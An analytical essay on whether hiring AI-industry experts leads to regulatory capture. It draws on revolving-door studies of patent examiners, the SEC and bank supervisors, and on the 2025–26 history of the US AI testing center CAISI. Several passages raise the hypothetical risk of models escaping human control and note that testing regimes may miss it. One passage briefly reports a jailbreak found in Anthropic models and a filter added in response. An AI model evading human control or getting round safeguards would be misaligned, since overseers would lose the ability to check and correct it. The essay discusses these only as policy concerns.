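Sriram Krishnan, whom Donald Trump chose as a senior White House adviser on AI in December 2024, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm had announced that it would give money to political candidates who shared its views on technology. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If Krishnan shares that outlook, selling investments would not change it. But the outlook is not hidden. Trump had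 campaigned on repealing the previous administration's AI order, and a president is entitled to pick advisers who agree with the programme he was elected on.

Sacks and Krishnan are imperfect examples of the kind of expert the argument describes. Both know technology businesses well, but neither made a career in AI research, and an agency would not hire either of them to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

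The US Tech Force recruits people who are closer to the technical work. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for around two years. Most are early in their careers, but partner companies such as Google, Nvidia and OpenAI can also nominate experienced managers, who take leave from their company and become federal employees. Companies could not lend these managers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which excludes ordinary businesses.

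Scott Kupor, the office's director and another former Andreessen Horowitz executive, said at the launch that the office had worked through the conflict-of-interest questions and did not expect them to keep people from joining. The law partly supports him, because it treats the finances of an organisation that has agreed to employ an official in future much like the official's own. A manager on leave from OpenAI would therefore normally need a waiver to work on something that directly affected OpenAI's finances. The law has much less effect on a 25-year-old who hopes to work at Google one day but hasn't yet applied. Many Tech Force members will have similar hopes, since the partner companies have said they will consider them for jobs afterwards. Most of the work is building software for agencies, so any favouritism is more likely to affect what the government buys than how it regulates AI.

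Disclosure forms don't record friendships or habits of thought. Collin Burns gave up Anthropic equity to run CAISI, and White House officials still worried about his connection to the company. As one example of cultural capture, Wei and colleagues describe a regulator who used to be a business executive and still sees people in that business as members of the same trade. None of their interviewees said that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, though researchers have described this in finance. That may only be because governments had hired few people from AI companies by early 2024.

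Ethics officials may miss even financial ties. An academic told Wei and colleagues that conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because reviewers often didn't know the industry or what its jobs involved.

### Do the ties change anyone's judgement?

Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. O was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after leaving office he helped found the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. His public position changed along with his interests. This suggests that interests can shape people's views, but people who lobby for their own company may not believe everything they say, and O was leaving government rather than joining it.

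Some people leave AI companies because they distrust them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing seemed likely to cost his family most of its wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' equity. A government that hired people like this would get inside knowledge from staff with little loyalty to their old employer. They might have the opposite bias, because someone who left after a bitter dispute could be too hard on that employer or too easy on its rivals.

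Former employees of AI companies have a wide range of views, and the government chooses which of them to hire. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". Politicians can likewise hire people who already agree with them. An administration that wants light regulation will find plenty of capable people in industry who sincerely believe that AI companies need little supervision, while one that wants strict regulation can look for people who resigned in alarm.

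It is hard to tell whether experts' ties to AI companies influence policy. Suppose a government appoints several people from AI companies and then weakens its AI rules. The appointees may have caused the change, or the politicians may have already wanted weaker rules and picked appointees who agreed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare officials who serve under the same politicians and do similar work but have different backgrounds. Nobody has done this for AI, partly because there are still so few such officials.

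### Do other officials defer to them?

An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that some executives who oppose regulation try to win deference by dismissing outside experts as out of date. These executives say that the people who really understand AI are "the builders", the engineers who make AI systems, and that anyone with enough technical knowledge would see that there is nothing to fear. This is wrong about the builders themselves, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

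The claim may still persuade an official who cannot tell which engineers are typical. Elected officials may also copy the views of technology executives because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", according to an employee of a European think tank.

According to the former congressional staffer, companies like to move an argument into technical detail. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. An agency with its own engineers could respond to these technical arguments, although the staffer also thought that technical staff made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely.

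Agenda-setting, the channel that interviewees raised most often, can work without anyone making an argument. Several interviewees worried that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were becoming the starting point for regulation. Dickinson says that large companies present their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors will struggle to adopt them. A new official who helped write one of these policies will naturally suggest it as a model, and colleagues who have never written one may be glad to have it.

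The result may be good regulation, since the companies have done much of the work on testing dangerous models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can often be beneficial. But a rule copied from what a company already does won't make that company do any more. If the company has overlooked a way its models could escape human control, the rule won't cover it either. For existential risk, this is probably the most worrying form of capture, because it can happen without financial ties or noticeable disagreement.

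Evidence from public consultations is less worrying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies about possible AI rules. Business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. If companies were winning by overwhelming officials with technical material, we would expect the opposite. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

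Public comments are only the visible part of the process, though. A company that can talk to officials privately, or whose former employees have become officials, has less need to cite sources in its public comments. Tran and colleagues also counted the sources people cited, which may have little to do with what persuaded officials.

Officials can also defer too little to experts. FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists, and an AI expert in a testing office may likewise have little power over a political appointee who wants a model released, whatever the expert thinks of the company.

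### Does policy bend?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies and "playing victim", and checked 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

The articles came from two collections. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, and Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles at random from 100 that the experts had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. To choose these, Birhane and colleagues started with more than 24,000 Google News results, kept only those from Reuters, searched the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust", and picked out relevant stories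 by hand. They took the 75 from the 181 that remained.

The choice of articles had a large effect on the findings. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the experts' articles and 5% of the Reuters stories. There were ten revolving door cases in total, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned a stake in a company while in office.

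Identifying a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence didn't support. This is a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but another team could easily have reached a total well above or below 249.

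A collection of news stories like this can show that industry influence exists and takes many forms, but not how much it changed policy. A story about a private meeting between a minister and a chief executive counts as one instance whether the minister then rewrote a law or ignored the executive. To measure the effect, researchers would also need cases in which companies tried to influence policy and failed, and some idea of what governments would have done without the companies' influence. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show a causal effect on regulation, but they still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Some of their most common mechanisms, such as disregarding existing law, needn't involve influencing policymakers, so many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

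In December 2025, while Sacks was in government, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that is a good test of both parts of that definition. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal money. Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban on state regulation, but a president cannot repeal state laws. The order also gave Sacks's office a role in carrying it out.

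People disagree about whether the order went against the public interest. Its supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and be hardest on small ones. Its critics pointed out that Congress had passed nothing to replace the state laws. The critics' position was mainstream, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that year to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On catastrophic risk, the critics have the stronger case, because California had just required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and no federal law did the same.

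It is harder to show that industry influence produced the order. Sacks had come from industry, which Wei and colleagues count as a channel of influence, and many of the companies that he and Craft had invested in stood to gain from fewer state rules. But Trump favoured deregulation before appointing Sacks, and large technology companies were lobbying against state laws from outside government. Sacks had also argued openly for light regulation, and had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by stirring up fear. An adviser with the same opinions and no investments might well have recommended the same order. Sacks had a clear conflict of interest, but the order remains only a possible case of capture unless drafts or meeting records show that he obtained something such an adviser would not have.

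## What do other industries show about officials who move to and from the firms they regulate?

Researchers can't isolate the effect of Sacks's investments on his work as a White House adviser in 2025, because they can't compare him with an adviser who shared his opinions but not his investments. But where many officials make similar decisions, researchers can compare those who move between government and industry with colleagues who don't. Economists have done this for patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors, among others. Most of their studies are about officials who leave for industry, while the worry about AI experts is mainly about those who come from it. Departures still matter for AI, since someone who came from a company may well hope to go back.

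### What a future employer pays for

An official who wants a job in industry might be lenient with companies that could hire them. Economists call this the rent-seeking or quid pro quo hypothesis, though not wanting to annoy a likely employer is enough, even without a deal. According to the competing human capital hypothesis, employers want people who know the rules thoroughly and have shown they can win cases, so ambitious officials demonstrate their skill by working harder and treating companies more strictly. Officials who later leave for industry should have been more lenient than colleagues who stayed if rent-seeking dominates, and stricter if employers pay mainly for skill.

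Tough officials don't always serve the public better than lenient ones. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a possibility called regulatory schooling, in which officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for their help with those rules. An AI policy official with that incentive might write a long testing standard that did little for safety.

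Zheng notes in *The revolving door* that a growing number of studies either find no conclusive evidence of capture or find that the revolving door makes regulators more aggressive. The best evidence of capture comes from the US patent office, which few people think of as a regulator.

### Patent examiners

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Patent examiners decide, with little real supervision, whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a law firm may pay a new patent attorney as much as $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them,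 a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, which was 63% overall.

This could happen without any favouritism. Generous examiners might also be the most inclined to leave. The firms that hire examiners might file better applications. Or an examiner who happened to get several good applications from one firm might come to admire it and apply for a job there, in which case the decisions led to the job, rather than the prospect of a job influencing the decisions.

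To rule out simpler explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated the future employer and other firms, and allowed for how often each firm succeeded with other examiners. Examiners also couldn't pick easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit.

Tabakovic and Wollmann then looked for other signs that the prospect of a job was affecting decisions. Examiners were also more lenient towards firms they might have joined but didn't, granting 6.2% to 11% more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. They favoured their future employers by an average of 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth but 7.4 points in weak years, when firms were hiring fewer examiners. People often look for work near their old university, a tie that predates their time as examiners,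 so the researchers also compared grants to firms in those areas. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not.

The quality of the patents is even harder to explain innocently. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance. If examiners had granted them because the inventions were better, they should have received more citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that examiners and firms made explicit deals, and they think tacit understandings are more likely. An examiner's private reasons for liking a firm could explain these grants only if those reasons grew stronger when the job market did.

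### Securities lawyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, loses many of its lawyers to firms that defend companies against it. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

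As a group, SEC lawyers who left for law firms differed little from their colleagues in how toughly they had enforced the law, although they had won larger damages in cases that involved any. But those who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher. A move from the median to the 75th percentile in how much a firm specialised in this work was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood that the SEC would charge the chief executive.

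There were exceptions. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were less likely to have brought cases with criminal proceedings if they were based in Washington, close to the agency's leadership. Law firms that employed many former SEC lawyers also got lower damages for their clients, which suggests that old friendships may have helped.

Here too, the link between careers and decisions need not be causal, because able lawyers may both win bigger cases and attract better job offers. The main result held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and how likely each lawyer was to leave. They add that the explanation may not matter much for policy, since the public got tougher enforcement either way. But it matters for predicting what would happen elsewhere, because the prospect of a future job can make officials work harder only if they respond to it.

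The SEC study also has a large gap because it covers only cases in which the SEC decided to sue. The easiest favour to hide would be dropping an investigation before then, and the SEC doesn't disclose whom it investigated but didn't sue. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the study measures career incentives and oversight. The measure of career incentives is certainly rough, since it counts how many times a law firm appears for the defence in the same set of cases.

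### Tough in general, lenient towards one firm

The patent and SEC studies address different questions, so their results need not conflict. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated the particular firm that later hired them. deHaan and colleagues could not do this, because none of the SEC lawyers in their sample joined a law firm they had litigated against. An official could be rigorous with most companies, and earn a good reputation for it, while going easy on the one they hope to join.

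Studies of credit analysts suggest that some favor the companies that later hire them. These analysts work for private rating agencies, not governments, but they too judge companies they may go on to join. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, and found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

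In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) studied analysts who rate securitised debt, loans that banks bundle together and sell to investors. Banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate when they had a better chance of a bank job. But in an earlier version of the paper, Kempf reported that analysts who left for banks were no more accurate than their colleagues on securities that their future employer had underwritten.

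| Group | Treatment of a future employer | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | More grants, for patents that receive fewer citations | Patents with about 6–9% more citations than colleagues' patents |
| SEC trial lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | No cases to examine | Tougher, if they later joined specialist defence firms |
| Corporate credit analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues) | Inflated ratings | No sign of inflation |
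| Securitised-debt analysts (Kempf) | No more accurate than colleagues | More accurate than colleagues |

An agency's average record can therefore be misleading, because staff who hope to leave may improve most of the agency's work but make it worse at dealing with the firm they would most like to join.

### Banks and their supervisors

Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former banking regulators from a professional networking site. More supervisors moved to industry when enforcement was heavy, and the number of people joining the regulatory agencies rose by even more. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have moved to industry at those times. The pattern fits the idea that banks pay for knowledge of strict rules. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve", because total numbers of arrivals and departures can't show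 whether a particular supervisor did a particular bank a favour.

Their figures are more useful for showing how hard it is to keep experts. About 88% of people who started as banking regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years earlier than others.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. On average, a firm's share price rose 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced the hire. In the next quarter, firm-specific swings in its share price shrank by about 7.5% of their average size, and the firm reduced its borrowing. These changes suggest that firms often hired the regulators to help manage risk.

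Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or lighter enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, and bank supervisors do much of their work in private. They conclude that if regulators are trading favours for jobs, they aren't doing it flagrantly. Former officials' connections do seem to be valuable to the companies that hire them. Luechinger and Moser (2020), in *The European Commission and the revolving door*, found that share prices rose when companies hired former EU commissioners, and rose more when the hire came within two years of the commissioner leaving office, while their contacts and inside knowledge were fresh.

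### Officials who came from industry

The oldest evidence on officials who come from industry concerns the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. Two studies, by William Gormley in 1979 and Jeffrey Cohen in 1986, found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry. DeHaan and colleagues point out that the effect of this experience is hard to separate from that of the commissioners' party politics. It is similarly hard to separate the influence of Sacks's investments from that of the views he already held.

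deHaan and colleagues also tested whether SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were more lenient. They knew what the lawyer had done before joining the SEC in 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come from a private firm. These lawyers were no more lenient than the others on any of the three measures, even if their old firm often defended clients against the SEC. Of these studies, this comes closest to testing whether former industry staff favor their old industry, and the result counts against the AI capture argument. But the sample is so small that the test could have missed a moderate difference.

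Comparing colleagues will also miss any bias that the whole office shares. If former defence lawyers had shaped how everyone at the SEC thought about companies, a lawyer hired straight from law school would soon think the same way. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, reported that in January 2020 none of the upper or middle managers in the SEC's enforcement division had ever worked for lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. It suggested that this might be cultural capture. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and argue that people have overlooked another risk of capture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes this risk as cultural bias that enters through the heads of SEC divisions. Such a bias would affect everyone who worked under them.

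Investors expect companies to benefit when people connected to them enter government. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) examined 85 cases in which someone connected to a listed company was appointed to a senior post in the US Defense Department. On the day of the announcement, the company's shares rose an average of 0.82% more than their usual relationship with the market would predict. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be $82 million. The rise was larger for former board members, the most senior posts and more surprising appointments.

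One case shows why investors might expect this. Gerald Cann, who had run undersea warfare at the defence contractor General Dynamics, became an assistant secretary of the Navy and had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed at the company. But share prices reflect investors' expectations and don't measure what an official does. The company might gain because a former executive understands what its products can do, or because the appointment shows that the department already wanted more of that kind of weapon. Luechinger and Moser also cite an earlier study of Dick Cheney, who went from running the oil services company Halliburton to the vice-presidency. It found that shares in companies connected to Cheney did not react significantly to important news about him, including news about his health.

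More recent work suggests that studies of this kind may underestimate the effect, because investors often expect an appointment before it becomes official. If they already think a nomination is 60% likely, the announcement adds only the remaining 40% of the effect to the share price. A 0.5% rise would therefore imply that the appointment's full value was 1.25% of the share price. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, used betting odds to correct for this when company executives and directors joined the cabinets of Joe Biden and the first Trump administration. They found that the companies' share prices rose substantially when a nomination raised the odds.

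In another recent study, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang compared the work of federal regulators who had revolving-door careers with that of regulators who did not. Those who moved between sectors took more enforcement actions and oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, which Duchin and colleagues interpret as evidence against capture. The finding does suggest that people from industry are active once in office. But agencies may give experienced people the busiest jobs, and officials who planned to sell their knowledge of the rules would favour complex ones. The comparison also covers whole careers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having come from industry.

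### How much of this applies to AI?

We can use the patent study to guess, very roughly, the chance of capture in the earlier worked example, where the office full of experts lost its advantage once that chance passed 40%. Since 37% of all patent applications failed, an approval rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher means that examiners approved roughly a quarter to a third of the future employer's applications that would otherwise have failed. If AI testers overlooked real hazards at that rate, the expert office would still do better, but not by a wide margin. The figure applies only to officials judging a firm that later hired them, which most officials never do. Several things could make the problem worse in AI.

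AI testers have few likely employers. Departing patent examiners can choose from many law firms, and an SEC lawyer can join a firm they have never faced in court. Someone who tests frontier models for two years will probably have tested models from every frontier company likely to hire them, so leniency towards possible employers could affect nearly all of their work. In a study of the 20 biggest diversified US banks, Brezis and Cariolle found that regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections they gain in office, were more likely to go to the top five. University labs and non-profit testers such as METR offer AI experts some alternatives, and these employers have more reason to value a record of tough testing.

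AI companies also have less reason to reward toughness than the law firms in the SEC study. Those firms make money by defending clients against the SEC, so they pay for people who know how it brings a case. CAISI doesn't fine or license anyone, and AI companies want its staff mainly for their understanding of models. A tester who finds a subtle flaw may impress a company's safety team, though perhaps not if the finding publicly embarrasses the company before a major release. The incentive to be tough would probably grow if AI rules became binding and companies needed people who knew how regulators enforced them.

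The money at stake also differs. Patent examiners stood to gain tens of thousands of dollars a year in salary, while AI researchers may own or hope for company shares worth far more, like the equity Collin Burns gave up to run CAISI. The defence study can't show what happens when officials keep such shares, because a Senate rule required Pentagon appointees to sell their holdings in more than 48,000 companies with department contracts. Larger sums are probably more tempting, but none of these studies shows how much more.

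Researchers may not be able to measure the effect in AI directly for a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the smaller patent estimate, they would need about 470 comparable decisions from each group of officials, in an office that assigns work at random. AI testing offices date only from 2023, and their teams produce technical findings that are much harder to compare than patent grants or refusals. Patent researchers could also check examiners' decisions against later citations, but if an AI tester wrongly dismisses a sign that a model could escape human control, there may be nothing to check that decision against until the model escapes.

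## What happened when the United States and Britain hired AI experts?

The American and British testing institutes hired people from AI companies at about the same time and for much the same work. By the summer of 2026, the British institute had real influence over its government, while the American one had very little. This makes them useful to compare, though both are too small and too new for anyone to study their staff as economists have studied patent examiners.

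### The American institute under two presidents

In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that called on leading AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of that order, according to South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, not a company. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under Kelly the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

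The technical work fell to people such as Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. Some critics objected to Christiano, but more because of links to the effective altruism movement than because of past work at OpenAI.

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Later that month, Fortune (2025) warned that layoffs of recently hired federal workers might be fatal to the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year. The institute survived, but an office that has recently hired most of its experts can lose them quickly.

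Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the center would do much of what it had done before, including testing models for national security risks, but would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that some later model will escape human control. A strict reading of the new remit therefore leaves out much of existential risk, however good the testers are.

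### Burns and Fall

There are two accounts of how Collin Burns lost the director's job in April 2026. In the Washington Post's version, as summarised by the trade publication MeriTalk, Burns was already serving as director when the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder version, in which its correspondent, Mitchell, wrote that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". According to a note under the article, it originally described Burns as leaving CAISI.

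Later reporting fits the Post's version better. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the White House "abruptly" asked Burns to resign days after he began leading CAISI. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, though the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview model. The Commerce Department's only public explanation was that it had decided to go in a different direction.

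A precaution against capture would have been reasonable. Within two months CAISI was testing whether Anthropic had fixed a weakness in its most powerful models. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity, but he would still have been in charge of judging his recent colleagues' work.

But the administration didn't apply that standard to other people. David Sacks received ethics waivers and remained an adviser while he and his firm held hundreds of technology investments. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Elon Musk's company xAI. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026), Krishnan was on the team that helped get xAI, Google and Microsoft to give the government early access to their models. If the White House had mainly feared industry influence, it could have kept Burns away from decisions about Anthropic, and it would have questioned Sacks's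 and Krishnan's industry ties too. The feud explains the removal better than a general worry about capture, although some officials involved may sincerely have worried about both.

Whatever the motive, CAISI lost someone with inside knowledge of two frontier companies. The next candidate with a similar background will know how much Burns gave up for a job that lasted four days.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no comparable ties. Fall had held posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, then spent three years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department official then said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim, but in April the department had introduced Fall simply as the center's next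 director. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, and previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. In early December the center still had no permanent director.

For nearly all of 2026, nobody from a frontier AI company ran CAISI, yet it grew weaker over those months. This is evidence against the view that having company people in charge is what makes such an office weak.

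### The halt to public reports

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was good enough at hacking to alarm a government that had mostly left AI companies alone. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

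The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing frontier models for two years, though the drafters must consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but very good at helping someone design a pathogen, or at evading human control, would fall below it.

Within about a week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, testing continued internally. The White House had already made the center take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There is a case for some secrecy, since a detailed report on what a model can attack might help attackers. But without published assessments,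 the public can't tell whether the testers are being strict.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democrat Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask why Burns and Fall had gone and why officials had blocked the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

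The halt did not apply to Chinese models. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its findings. On 23 July the American and British institutes released a joint study of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. One of their tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models that were best at hacking. It also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on whether Chinese models repeat state propaganda, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to study.

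Americans could therefore read in an official report that a Chinese company's safeguards had failed, but could no longer expect a similar report about an American company. This tilts public information in favour of American industry, as capture would, but Wei and colleagues' definition requires industry influence to have produced the bad outcome, and there is little sign that it did. The push came from security officials who wanted control of testing. OpenAI, the best-known company to take a side, took the other side, lobbying to preserve CAISI's role and publicly calling for it to have more resources.

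OpenAI's lobbying for CAISI is weak evidence of whether the office was tough on it. Companies had reason to fear that security officials would judge their models too risky and delay releases, so CAISI, a civilian office with no power to do that, may have looked like the safer choice. A company would also defend a testing office that it thought it had captured. But OpenAI might equally have valued competent testers, whose reports customers would trust more.

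### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the administration took two models off the market. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found what it described as a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. After reading it, Amodei called back to say that the company would in effect have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the aim.

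Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic said a new filter blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had described, though it also flagged harmless requests more often.

CAISI's part in the original decision seems to have been small, and a call from a company did more to start the process than any findings by the government's own testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written that July, says that Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do and that the center appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

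The center had more say over the terms on which the models came back. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and made it do more. If that is right, technical staff did their job by checking a company's assurance and rejecting it. But Anthropic gave a much more favorable account of itself, saying that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

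Both statements can be true, since a safeguard may be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what officials want. But one comes from an anonymous official defending the government's decision and the other from the company. CAISI could have settled the matter by publishing its results, though the administration had told it a few days earlier to stop publishing them. The only on-the-record account of the center's verdict on Anthropic's safeguards is therefore Anthropic's own. This is a more serious version of the problem Reich worried about, that people would mistake narrow tests for a certificate of safety.

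Nobody outside the government can yet say how far the feud with Anthropic influenced the controls. Cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness, which would make it odd to single out one company. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated (*They screwed us*, 2026). A week after the models went offline, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* said it was still unclear whether the administration had acted out of concern for security, dislike of Anthropic or both.

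The episode showed that the federal government could remove two of the world's most capable models with a letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime. That power belonged to Lutnick and the president, and no rule required them to consult CAISI first or follow its advice.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI stayed at the edge of policy over the summer. NDTV noted that it was not part of Gold Eagle, a programme the White House launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, and in October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarised that report, the three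 would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the center six months earlier, at about the time Burns arrived and left.

In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two former government officials, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Defenders of the arrangement say that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which is a serious argument given how many decisions the center has been excluded from. Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings to suit the technology industry.

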